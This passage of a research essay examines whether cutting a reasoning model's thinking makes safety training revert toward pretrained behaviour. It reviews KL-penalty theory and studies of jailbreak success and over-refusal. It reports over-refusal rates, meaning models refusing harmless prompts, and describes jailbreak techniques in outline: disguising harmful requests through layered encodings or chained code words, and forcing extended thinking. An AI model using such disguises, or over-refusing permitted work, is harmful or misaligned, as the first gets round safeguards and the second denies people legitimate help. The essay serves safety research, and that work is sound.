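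The human evidence, if anything, suggests that training can move a default. Ortega and Stocker's participants acquired most of theirs in 90 practice trials. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes evidence that people who keep meeting selfish partners gradually become selfish in their quick choices too. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports that the apparent effect of haste faded among online participants, who by 2013 had typically played about ten such games. (That decline is weaker evidence, since the original effect may never have been real.)

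Tiredness is a less important difference and weakens the inference only slightly. Ortega and Stocker's sessions lasted between 50 and 130 minutes, long enough for concentration to slip, whereas a transformer performs the same computation on its thousandth separate prompt as on its first. Very long conversations can make a model less reliable, but starting a new one removes the problem. Even in people, researchers disagree about how tiredness affects self-control. Capraro's earlier review cites meta-analyses in which the effect may be zero after correction for publication bias, as well as objections to those analyses. The puzzle experiment also compared short and long trials within the same sessions, so its main result doesn't depend on fatigue.

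People usually know when they are in a hurry. Participants in the 2017 replication watched a countdown, and someone who expects to run out of time can choose a quicker method from the start. A model under budget forcing may get no warning of a cutoff, in which case it can't plan for one. It also can't miss the deadline, so researchers avoid the selection problem that distorted the results of the cooperation studies. The difference in warning weakens the comparison with those studies, but it hardly affects the comparison with the puzzle experiment. Ortega and Stocker deliberately hid the length of each trial, so their participants were in nearly the same position as a model whose thinking gets cut off.

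Even there, people and models differ in what happens when they are cut off. When a trial ended, the participant's current setting of the three circles counted as the answer. A model cut off while thinking may not have settled on an answer, and it has to write one with its unfinished thinking still in context, which can influence what it writes. If the thinking so far has only explained how identity thieves operate, the answer may continue in the same direction. The theory doesn't account for this because its agent draws complete options and either accepts or rejects them. The comparison with people therefore fits better when thinking is off from the start than when it is stopped midway.

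Effort settings are different because the model doesn't run out of anything. At low effort it could go on thinking, but it stops early because its developers trained it to. The closest human experiments are the six that told people to rely on emotion. That instruction raised cooperation by about 15 points, while real time pressure had almost no effect. Kvarven and colleagues suggest that participants heard the instruction as a request to be nice. A model could similarly have learned that "low" calls for a certain style of answer, such as brisk compliance. We therefore can't infer how effort settings affect a model from how time pressure affects people. The formula might still describe a trade-off between answer quality and length that the model learned in training, but that would need separate evidence.

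### Computations that need more steps than one pass allows

A short budget limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence, which is a reason to expect harm that doesn't depend on a comparison with people or on the pretrained prior. Within a single pass through a transformer, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of steps that each depend on the last can therefore pass through at most 60 layers before the model picks its next token. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but doesn't make this chain any longer.

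The model can get around the limit by writing tokens. Each chosen token goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. After 500 tokens of thinking, the chain could in principle run through 30,000 layers before the answer begins. Only the chosen token travels from the top layer back to the bottom, so the model has to write down its intermediate results to reuse them this way.

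Some long problems can be solved without a long chain of thought. If a prompt lists a thousand swaps among three cups and asks where the coin ends up, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish in about ten rounds, though a particular model may not have learned to do this. For other problems, such as running an arbitrary computer program step by step, nobody knows such a shortcut, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. If a problem is long enough and has no shortcut, a model that isn't allowed to think first can answer correctly only by luck, however strongly training rewarded correct answers.

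Recognizing a harmful request can require this kind of work, and a model with a short reasoning budget can then fail to recognize it. Someone might encode the request several times, or define a dozen code words in terms of one another so that the meaning appears only after a series of substitutions. Without thinking first, the model may start to comply, although it could still discover the meaning while writing the answer and stop.

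Training can also reduce the number of steps a model needs. Ortega and Stocker's puzzles belong to a family of logic problems, but the two researchers think practice probably taught people to recognize the right answer from visual features. The test included an unpracticed puzzle, a color-inverted copy of the most common one, and people didn't learn its solution, which fits this explanation well. Refusal training may similarly teach a model to recognize familiar kinds of harmful request in one pass, so that it needs to reason only when a request is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

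A model that misses such a disguise should still answer like an assistant, politely and in the usual format, because its tuned weights are working normally. A developer could train it to refuse anything it can't decode quickly. Cutting its thinking would then leave attack success low but raise over-refusal, since the model would also refuse harmless puzzles and ciphers.

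## What fine-tuning does to the pretrained prior

One common way to fine-tune a language model is to reward good responses and penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. This is mathematically the same problem that a bounded agent solves in the theory of bounded rationality. However, the trade-off between the reward and the penalty is fixed during training, and limiting the model's reasoning later doesn't change it.

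### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from what happens if training maximizes reward and nothing else. The best possible model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if other texts are nearly as good. In practice, such training makes a model repetitive and less fluent. Developers therefore often train the model π to maximize

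E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for response x, π₀ is a reference model (usually the one that training started from), and β sets the size of the penalty. This is the free energy from the theory with different names. The reward is the utility, π₀ is the default policy Q, and β is 1/α. If the reference is the base model, the optimum is

π*(x) = base(x) exp(reward(x)/β) / Z,

which is the Gibbs solution again. Take a base model that refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, and β = 0.25. Then α is 4 and the tuned model refuses 93% of the time, like the earlier agent with the risky default.

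Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained model is the prior, the reward is evidence about which responses are acceptable, and the tuned model is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on improving agents whose weights are inaccessible, gives a short proof of the same equivalence.

Some evidence suggests that real training runs behave roughly like this. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Yuntao Bai and others that the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. They say their account can't yet explain this, but the formula gives that curve in a simple case. If rewards under π₀ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a given α raises the average reward by ασ² and produces a KL divergence of α²σ²/2 nats. The gain is then σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This is only weak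 support, because other paths away from π₀ could produce a similar curve.

Actual training departs from the formula in at least three ways:

- The reference is often a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. That was the case in OpenAI's 2022 method. Even with α at zero, such a model would return to the imitation stage, which may already refuse many requests, and not to the base model.
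- β may matter less than when training stops. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with simply stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The effective α then depends on the length of training as well as on β.
- Some methods for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) studies one of them, DAPO, which limits the size of each update instead.

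### What a shorter budget leaves unchanged

In the theory, α represents the resources an agent has when it makes a decision. In fine-tuning, the developer sets β before training, and by the end of training its effect is in the weights. The tuned model doesn't draw a response from the base model and then decide whether to keep it. The model in the example refuses 93% of the time on its first draw, without any search, so taking away its thinking can't lower α.

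The same is true of an ideal model that thinks before it answers. Let z be the thinking and y the answer, and suppose that the reward depends only on the answer. The best policy gives each pair a probability proportional to π₀(z, y) exp(r(y)/β). For any particular z, the probability of an answer is then

π*(y | z) = π₀(y | z) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(z).

The exponential factor is the same whatever z contains, even if it is empty.

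A shorter budget can still change how often this model refuses, because it changes π₀(y | z). Suppose α is 2 and the prompt disguises a harmful request. The reference model would refuse 60% of the time after working out what the request means, but only 20% of the time without thinking. The tuned model would then refuse 92% of the time with thinking and 65% without. α is the same in both cases, and the 27-point drop occurs because the model recognizes the harmful request less often without thinking. A researcher who measured only refusals might attribute the drop to a lower α.

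The weak point in this argument is that it describes the best policy over every possible combination of thinking and answer, while real training adjusts a model only on a sample of them. If the model always thinks during safety training, it is never rewarded or penalized for an answer that follows an empty thinking block. Its direct answers then depend on earlier fine-tuning and on how well the later training generalizes. The hypothesis is most plausible in this case, because a model that learned to refuse only at the end of a long chain of thought might give direct answers much like those it gave before safety training.

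Reasoning models normally think before answering, but their direct answers are also good, at least on ordinary problems. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment that bypassed the thinking block by filling it with a statement that the thinking had finished. For a given number of tokens, the models were more accurate this way than when budget forcing cut off their normal thinking. However, they could still reason in the visible solution, and the problems did not test safety.

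*ARES* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, describes the KL penalty as a "thinking budget". It proves that limiting a model's divergence from its reference also limits how much training can lengthen its thinking on average. This doesn't imply that shortening a finished model's thinking moves its answers closer to the reference.

### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

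Best-of-n sampling is one common method in which computation at the time of answering has the effect expected under the theory. Software draws n answers from a model, scores each with a reward function and returns the highest-scoring one. If the answers come from a base model, the output follows the pretrained prior exactly when n = 1 and moves further from it as n grows.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) examines how far best-of-n sampling moves a model's output distribution from the original. Earlier papers had treated the KL divergence between the two as equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n, but the paper shows that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula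 is accurate when every possible output is so improbable that n draws seldom include the same one twice, which is common for long answers.

The table applies best-of-n to the choice between refusing and complying, with a reward function that prefers refusal. The selected answer is a refusal if any of the n draws is, so a base model that refuses 20% of the time refuses with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ after selection.

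| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Actual KL from the base model (nats) | Refusal, drawing from a base model that refuses 20% | Refusal, drawing from a tuned model that refuses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 59% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 97% | Almost 100% |

With only two possible responses, each n corresponds to a value of α. For the base model in the table, α is 0 at n = 1, about 1.75 at n = 4 and about 4.9 at n = 16. With more than two, best-of-n no longer matches the Gibbs solution exactly, but Beirami and colleagues cite later work showing that its trade-off between reward and divergence is optimal in the limit.

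Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering samples and fine-tuning can aim at the same target distribution. Filtering discards samples, while fine-tuning changes the weights. Limiting computation affects the two methods very differently. A base model served behind a best-of-16 filter would lose nearly all of its safety if the developer cut the number of samples from 16 to 1. A fine-tuned model that refuses 93% of the time on a single sample doesn't depend on drawing more.

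The last column of the table is closer to how a developer would use best-of-n with a chat model. The candidate answers come from the tuned model, so cutting n to 1 gives that model's ordinary answer. Thinking can also resemble a search, because a model may consider several replies before choosing one. But it generates those replies with its tuned weights, so there is no reason to expect the base model's answer if software stops the search early.

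### How far tuned models lie from their base models

The tuned model's default could still resemble the base model's if fine-tuning changed little. Several studies have measured the change, and the early ones found it surprisingly small.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares a tuned model, Llama-2-Chat, with its base model, using the tuned model's answers to 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, it measures how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's choice, given the same preceding text. That choice was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic words, such as "However" and "Here", and words that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on.

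Lin and colleagues kept supplying the base model with the tuned model's words, so their result doesn't mean that the two models would give similar answers on their own. A few different tokens near the start can change the whole response. For example, a base model can continue with a good answer after "Thank you for asking! The", but given only the question, it may repeat the question or invent new ones.

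Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at each token of the answers and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. With nothing added to their answers, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the tuned versions. This supports one part of the hypothesis, that the base model is less safe, at least for these two models. But when Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, and mainly lacked the tendency to begin one.

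Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models are trained. People who write example answers don't usually write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model soon begins its answers to harmful prompts with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

Shallow safety training changes a model most at the start of its response. This is a weakness, but it is also evidence against reversion to the pretrained prior. When such a model answers without reasoning first, its answer begins where the model should differ most from the base model.

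Both studies used chat models that didn't think before answering, and Yamaguchi and colleagues caution that findings about such models don't carry over straightforwardly to reasoning models. A reasoning model's first tokens are the start of its thinking, so it may settle on a refusal much later. (It may also settle early, since Ri and colleagues could often predict refusal from the model's internal state before it had written any thinking.)

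More recent work suggests that safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe text. The average between tokens 20 and 100 of a response rose from 3.3 under a standard method to 9.0, across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state also contains information about harm deeper into a response than its output suggests. The study inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the internal state at that point. The later the insertion, the easier it was to tell harmful text from harmless text. A tuned model can therefore choose nearly the same next word as its base model while its internal state still indicates that the text is harmful.

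Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems also changes a model's predictions at few token positions, but those few matter a great deal. *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the version trained with DAPO, more than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence from the base model, even though training included no KL penalty. In SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained version, the figure was over 98%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers changed many more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found that models trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer in KL divergence to their starting point than models trained on examples.

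The Qwen team then combined tokens from the two models within a single response. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the DAPO model scored about 45% and the base model about 8%. The researchers generated responses with the DAPO model but substituted the base model's choice at positions where the two diverged sharply. Replacing about 10% of the tokens, or 173 per response on average, lowered the DAPO model's score to roughly that of the base model. Conversely, inserting the DAPO model's choices at about 8% of positions raised the base model's score to more than 44%.

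The average distance per token is therefore a poor measure of whether two models behave alike, so a test of reversion should compare whole responses. The swaps also indicate that restoring a few of the base model's choices at the right positions would undo training, but cutting the thinking short doesn't restore them.

Other research does find that fine-tuned models return toward their pretrained behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer at first but deteriorated faster, and the decline slowed after the initial drop. Ji and colleagues interpret this as the model returning quickly to its pretrained distribution and then staying close to it. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with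 more pretraining.

Unsafe examples would make a model less safe even without any pull from pretraining, so the drop in safety alone is weak evidence for that pull. The dependence on the amount of pretraining is more convincing. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and links the pull to the training examples where the tuned model's predictions are furthest from the text it is being trained to produce. In both papers, though, a model moves back toward its pretrained behavior only when someone trains it further, and limiting its reasoning involves no further training.

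Pretraining can also affect a model's answers without any change to the weights. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on simple tasks such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The model decoded 92% of messages correctly when the right answer was very probable text, but only 47% when it was very improbable, although the procedure was the same. On all four tasks of this kind, the model also tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was improbable.

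That last result resembles rejection sampling, where an agent needs more draws to find an option that its default makes unlikely. But o1-preview chose how long to think, so the experiment doesn't show that less thinking would have made it more sensitive to the probability of the text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise while the model writes the answer or while it produces its chain of thought. If it arises in the chain of thought, more thinking might not remove it. It's also unclear what the finding implies for refusals, because after safety training a refusal is a very probable response to a harmful prompt.

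### A direct test of reversion

To test for reversion, a researcher needs three refusal rates on the same harmful prompts. Let B be the base model's rate, T_full the tuned model's rate with full thinking, and T_b its rate at a smaller budget b. The amount of reversion is the share of the distance back to the base model that the tuned model has covered:

R(b) = (T_full − T_b) / (T_full − B).

In a hypothetical example, the base model refuses 20% of the prompts, and the tuned model refuses 95% with full thinking and 90% with none. Removing the thinking closes 5 points of the 75-point gap between the models, so reversion is 5/75, or about 7%. A value of 100% would mean that limiting thinking lowers the tuned model's refusal rate to the base model's, and a negative value would mean that the tuned model refuses more often when it thinks less.

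The theory is stated in terms of α, and for a choice between two responses, a change in α is a change in log odds. On that scale, the tuned model's distance from its base model falls by 17%, from 4.33 units to 3.58. The two percentages describe the same data, so a researcher should choose the scale before running the test. On either scale, the result is far from the strict version of the hypothesis, in which removing thinking would reduce α to 0 and the refusal rate to 20%.

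Measuring an effect this small requires many prompts. With 500 prompts, each answered once per condition, the 95% interval around the 5-point drop would be roughly 2 to 8 points, so reversion could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Collecting several answers to each prompt and comparing the two conditions prompt by prompt would narrow the range.

The base model's rate is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on how the researcher presents the prompt. Researchers often put a few example exchanges before the question so that the model answers it instead of continuing the text. Lin and colleagues found that three well-chosen examples and some general instructions could make a strong base model about as good an assistant as a tuned one. If the examples include refusals or safety warnings, they will raise B and make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers should therefore use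 the same examples in every condition, then repeat the test with different ones.

*S1Arena-MM* has a useful way to set reasoning budgets. The model writes one chain of thought per question, up to 2,048 tokens, without knowing the budget. *S1Arena-MM* then cuts that same text at different points, so two budgets differ only in where the text is cut. The test should include both an empty thinking block and the model's official setting for turning thinking off, because they can give different results.

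Researchers can't tell from refusal rates alone whether a model has moved toward its base model, because complying more often brings it closer to any model that complies. A better test would use the checkpoints that some open-model developers publish from each stage of training. If a tuned model without thinking resembles the checkpoint from the imitation stage more than the base model, it has lost the effect of later training but hasn't returned to its pretrained prior. Researchers could also sort responses into refusals, full answers, cautious answers and text that merely continues the prompt. According to the theory, the probability of each type should be proportional to base^(1−λ) × tuned^λ, where λ falls from 1 to 0 as the reasoning budget shrinks and is the same for all four types at a given budget.

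Kou and colleagues ran much of this test on language instead of safety. One item, for example, is whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys do. Most people would say yes, although the sentence is also literally true if all of them play. The researchers gave such items to successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, without any thinking and with the same four examples in each prompt. The base model chose the everyday reading 75.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% after fine-tuning on chains of thought and 32.1% in the final model. This 43-point drop occurred with no thinking at all, so fine-tuning had changed the model's default reading.

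How far the default moved depended on the training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the same base model, left the rate at 78.2%. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rate instead rose to 85.9%, from 41.0% in the base model that Kou and colleagues used for comparison. The size of the gap in one model is therefore weak evidence of its size in another, and the same may be true of refusals.

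In a separate experiment, Kou and colleagues cut a model's own thinking at successive points and asked for an answer each time. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no thinking, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after its full thinking. The theory rules out such a rise and then fall. The larger Qwen3-32B had no such early rise. If refusals can follow the same pattern as Qwen3-8B's readings, comparing only full thinking with none could miss the thinking budget at which a model is least safe.

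Ri and colleagues compared refusals with thinking on and off, which gives T_full and T_b, but measuring reversion also requires B. Even with all three, the fall in refusals could come from recognition failure instead of reversion. A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by calculating reversion separately for different kinds of prompt. The numbers in this table are also invented, and show how often a model would refuse if removing its thinking caused either 20% reversion or recognition failure alone.

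| Prompts | Base model | Tuned, full thinking | Tuned, no thinking: 20% reversion | Tuned, no thinking: recognition failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 20% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Harmful but disguised | 20% | 85% | 72% | 45% |
| Disguised, with the meaning explained | 20% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Harmless but alarming | 2% | 7% | 6% | 12% |

Under reversion, R(b) is the same for every kind of prompt, and the model also refuses plainly harmful requests less often. Under recognition failure, R(b) is zero for plain requests and 62% for disguised ones. In the third row, which is the most informative, the researcher adds a sentence stating what the disguised request means, as the missing thinking would have done. If the model then refuses as often as it does with full thinking, it had failed to recognize the harm without the sentence. If it still complies more often, it has become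 more willing to help even when the meaning of the request is explained, as reversion predicts.

A real model could both revert toward its pretrained prior and fail to recognize disguised harmful requests. The drop in its refusal rate on plain requests would then put an upper limit on the effect of reversion, because a shifted refusal threshold could also contribute to that drop. Any additional drop on disguised requests would measure the recognition failure.

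## Experiments that remove thinking or cut it short

Ri and colleagues removed the thinking altogether from four open models. Three became more likely to refuse, and only GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to comply. If limiting a model's thinking undoes its safety training, removing all the thinking should do the most damage, so the results from those three models count against that idea.

### Four open models with thinking on and off

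Of the 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The other 500 came from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and other serious crime. The 2,885 harmless prompts came from three collections of requests that models often refuse by mistake. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers with thinking and 32 without. Four classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a prompt counted as refused if more than half of its 32 answers were refusals.

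Depending on the model and prompt set, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same label with and without thinking. When labels changed, they moved in the same direction for harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives each model's error rates with thinking on, the sensitivity (d′) calculated from them, and the effect of removing thinking.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | d′ | Effect of removing the thinking |
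|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.4 | Refuses more of both |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.3 | Refuses more of both |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.4 | Refuses more of both |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.8 | Complies more with both |

No model improved on both error rates with thinking on. Ri and colleagues found much the same result when they counted every shift in a prompt's refusal rate, however small, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

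Reversion should have made the first three models refuse less, so this is evidence against it in their case. Recognition failure doesn't explain their behavior either, because it predicts that they would comply more with disguised requests.

GPT-OSS-20B behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Without thinking, it complied with more harmful prompts and refused fewer harmless ones, which fits reversion to the pretrained prior or a shifted refusal threshold better than a failure to recognize harm. But OpenAI taught this model to reason over written safety policies, so some of its safety training may take effect only while it thinks. This could produce the same result without any reversion to the prior.

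Ri and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results how far GPT-OSS-20B moved toward its pretrained prior. The problem is worse for Qwen3-8B, which refused only about 13% of the harmful prompts even with full thinking. Its base model's refusal rate could plausibly be higher or lower than that, depending on how the classifiers label answers that just continue the prompt, so even the sign of R(b) is uncertain.

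A separate problem is that d′ was low even with full thinking. The models could hardly tell these harmful prompts from the harmless ones, so removing thinking could not reduce that ability much further. Easier prompts might give a different result. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86% of the WildJailbreak prompts but only 12% of those in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The comparison of thinking on and off covered only the harder prompts, so it can't show whether removing thinking affects responses to plain and disguised requests differently.

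Ri and colleagues also cut each chain of thought at a fraction of its natural length and, in other runs, blocked the closing marker so that the model had to keep thinking. More thinking tended to raise compliance in most of the models, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both kinds of prompt. Making the models think past their natural stopping point had little effect.

The study's two main stated limits are that it tested only open models of moderate size and that it measured only refusal and compliance, leaving out deception, privacy, factual accuracy and conversations with several turns. On model size and openness, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, offers some support from larger closed models. It compared reasoning and standard modes in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The rate at which the models declined in their own voice differed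 by at most 1.5 percentage points between modes. The wording changed more in Qwen3-32B, where reasoning cut the share of refusals that gave no explanation from 18.3% to 8.9%.

### How early the outcome is settled

To find out when the thinking settles the outcome, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per prompt and cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. After every cut they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, the score for that cut is

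4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and averages 0.875 if each answer is a coin flip. At the 20% cut, the average score was already below 0.2 for every model. A single dissenting answer in eight gives a score of 0.44, so more than half of these cuts must have produced eight matching outcomes.

Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the model's early direction. The score alone doesn't establish that, because it compares answers given after the same cut. A model could refuse all eight times at the 20% cut and comply all eight times at the 100% cut, and the score would be zero at both.

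A second experiment compares different points in the same chain of thought. On 500 prompts, three other language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the text swung from one side to the other, and sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each swing. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought contained a swing. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no significant difference to the answers, and about three quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a swing did matter, it nearly always pushed the answers in the direction the text suggested. So the thinking can change the answer, but on these prompts it seldom did.

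Whether a model will refuse is also partly predictable before the thinking begins. Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from each model's internal state at the first thinking token whether the final answer would be a refusal. On prompts left out of its training, the probe had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the word the model had written did little better than chance, with 0.50 to 0.60 on the combined prompts. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

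A probe can predict the outcome well even if the model hasn't decided yet, because it may be detecting the prompt's topic or how dangerous the prompt looks, either of which would correlate with the outcome. Testing for causation requires altering the internal state and seeing whether the behavior changes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a different choice, whether to call an outside tool. They could sometimes predict the choice before any thinking, and pushing the internal state along the predictive direction reversed it in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The chain of thought then often justified the new choice.

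Ri and colleagues leave open whether the early signal comes from pretraining, instruction tuning or later training. A probe on the base model's internal state could help answer that. If it predicted the tuned model's refusals equally well, pretraining would have supplied the information about which prompts look harmful. That result still wouldn't show the tuned model reverting to its pretrained prior, because the model could recognize a dangerous request using what it learned in pretraining and refuse it because of safety training.

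If the outcome is settled this early, adding safety text to the thinking should mostly make a model more cautious in general. Ri and colleagues applied nine published defenses to the four models, three that insert text during the thinking and six that retrain the model. None lowered both attack success and over-refusal in any model. Starting Olmo's thinking with "Let's think about safety first" cut attack success from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. Retraining GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning (a method called STAR-1) instead raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%.

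Ri and colleagues interpret this as movement along a trade-off between the two errors. However, with the added sentence, Olmo's sensitivity (d′) rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so it may have become slightly better at telling the prompts apart, while GPT-OSS-20B's falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

### The DeepSeek distilled models

Removing the thinking has a much larger effect on DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one's output. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that R1 had safety training but that DeepSeek documents none for the distilled models.

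Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, ran six of these models under four conditions:

- With full thinking, the model stopped when it chose to.
- With no thinking, the researchers gave it an empty thinking block.
- With brief thinking, they filled the block with a fixed sentence, "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much".
- With extended thinking, they replaced the closing marker, sometimes with "Wait", until they had done so ten times or the thinking reached 10,000 tokens.

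The table shows the percentage of safe responses to 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak.

| Model | StrongReject: full | None | Brief | Extended | WildJailbreak: full | None | Brief | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| R1-7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
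| R1-8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 | 48.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 52.0 |
| R1-14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 | 57.2 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 58.8 |
| R1-70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |

Every model was safest with no thinking and least safe with its usual amount of thinking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong default tendency to respond safely, which thinking can override.

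The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. A classifier judged the whole response, including the thinking, so a model that wrote something dangerous while thinking and then refused could count as unsafe. A response with an empty thinking block can't be marked unsafe for this reason. In a separate analysis of the R1 family on StrongReject, Jiang and colleagues found that 63.5% of the final answers were safe, but the thinking and the answer were both safe in only 41.1% of cases. On WildJailbreak the figures were 57.1% and 49.0%. Even if only the answers counted, removing the thinking would still have made these models much safer.

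A bigger gap in the evidence is that Jiang and colleagues used only harmful prompts for this comparison, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. A model that refused everything or wrote something useless would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a general reluctance to answer, as with the three models Ri and colleagues tested that refused more without thinking.

*SafeChain* also compares R1-70B with Llama-3.1-70B, the base model it ultimately descends from, but only with thinking on. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated R1-70B's answers safer on 76.6% of prompts. Removing the thinking made R1-70B safer still, which took it further from its base model on this measure. It may have moved back toward Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the safety-trained chat model that DeepSeek started from. GPT-4o chose that model's answers over R1-70B's in 45.7% of comparisons and R1-70B's in 32.3%.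 If so, R1-70B did fall back on an earlier stage of training, but that stage was safer than the one that followed it.

The same explanation doesn't work for R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B, because DeepSeek built them directly on base models. All three gave safe responses to 99.7% of the StrongReject prompts without thinking. Reverting to base model behavior could produce that result only if the base models were almost perfectly safe on those prompts. More likely, the three models learned to refuse from R1's examples.

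*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why thinking makes these models less safe. The researchers compared three distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, and measured how strongly each model's internal state pointed toward refusal. This refusal signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful prompt. At the first token they generated, it stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the distilled ones, which nearly always began their thinking with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright".

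When Yang and colleagues started the models' thinking with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", attack success on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-8B. A longer opening about thinking of safety first also lowered attack success, but it raised the error rate on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 13.2% to 38.0% in R1-7B and from 5.2% to 22.4% in R1-8B. The study compared these models with chat models, so it doesn't show whether their weaker signal at the first token resembles the base model's.

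An agreeable first word can't be the whole explanation, because the brief thinking in *SafeChain* also began with "Okay" and still made the models much safer, though it left out the reasoning that would normally have followed.

### The sentences that settle a refusal

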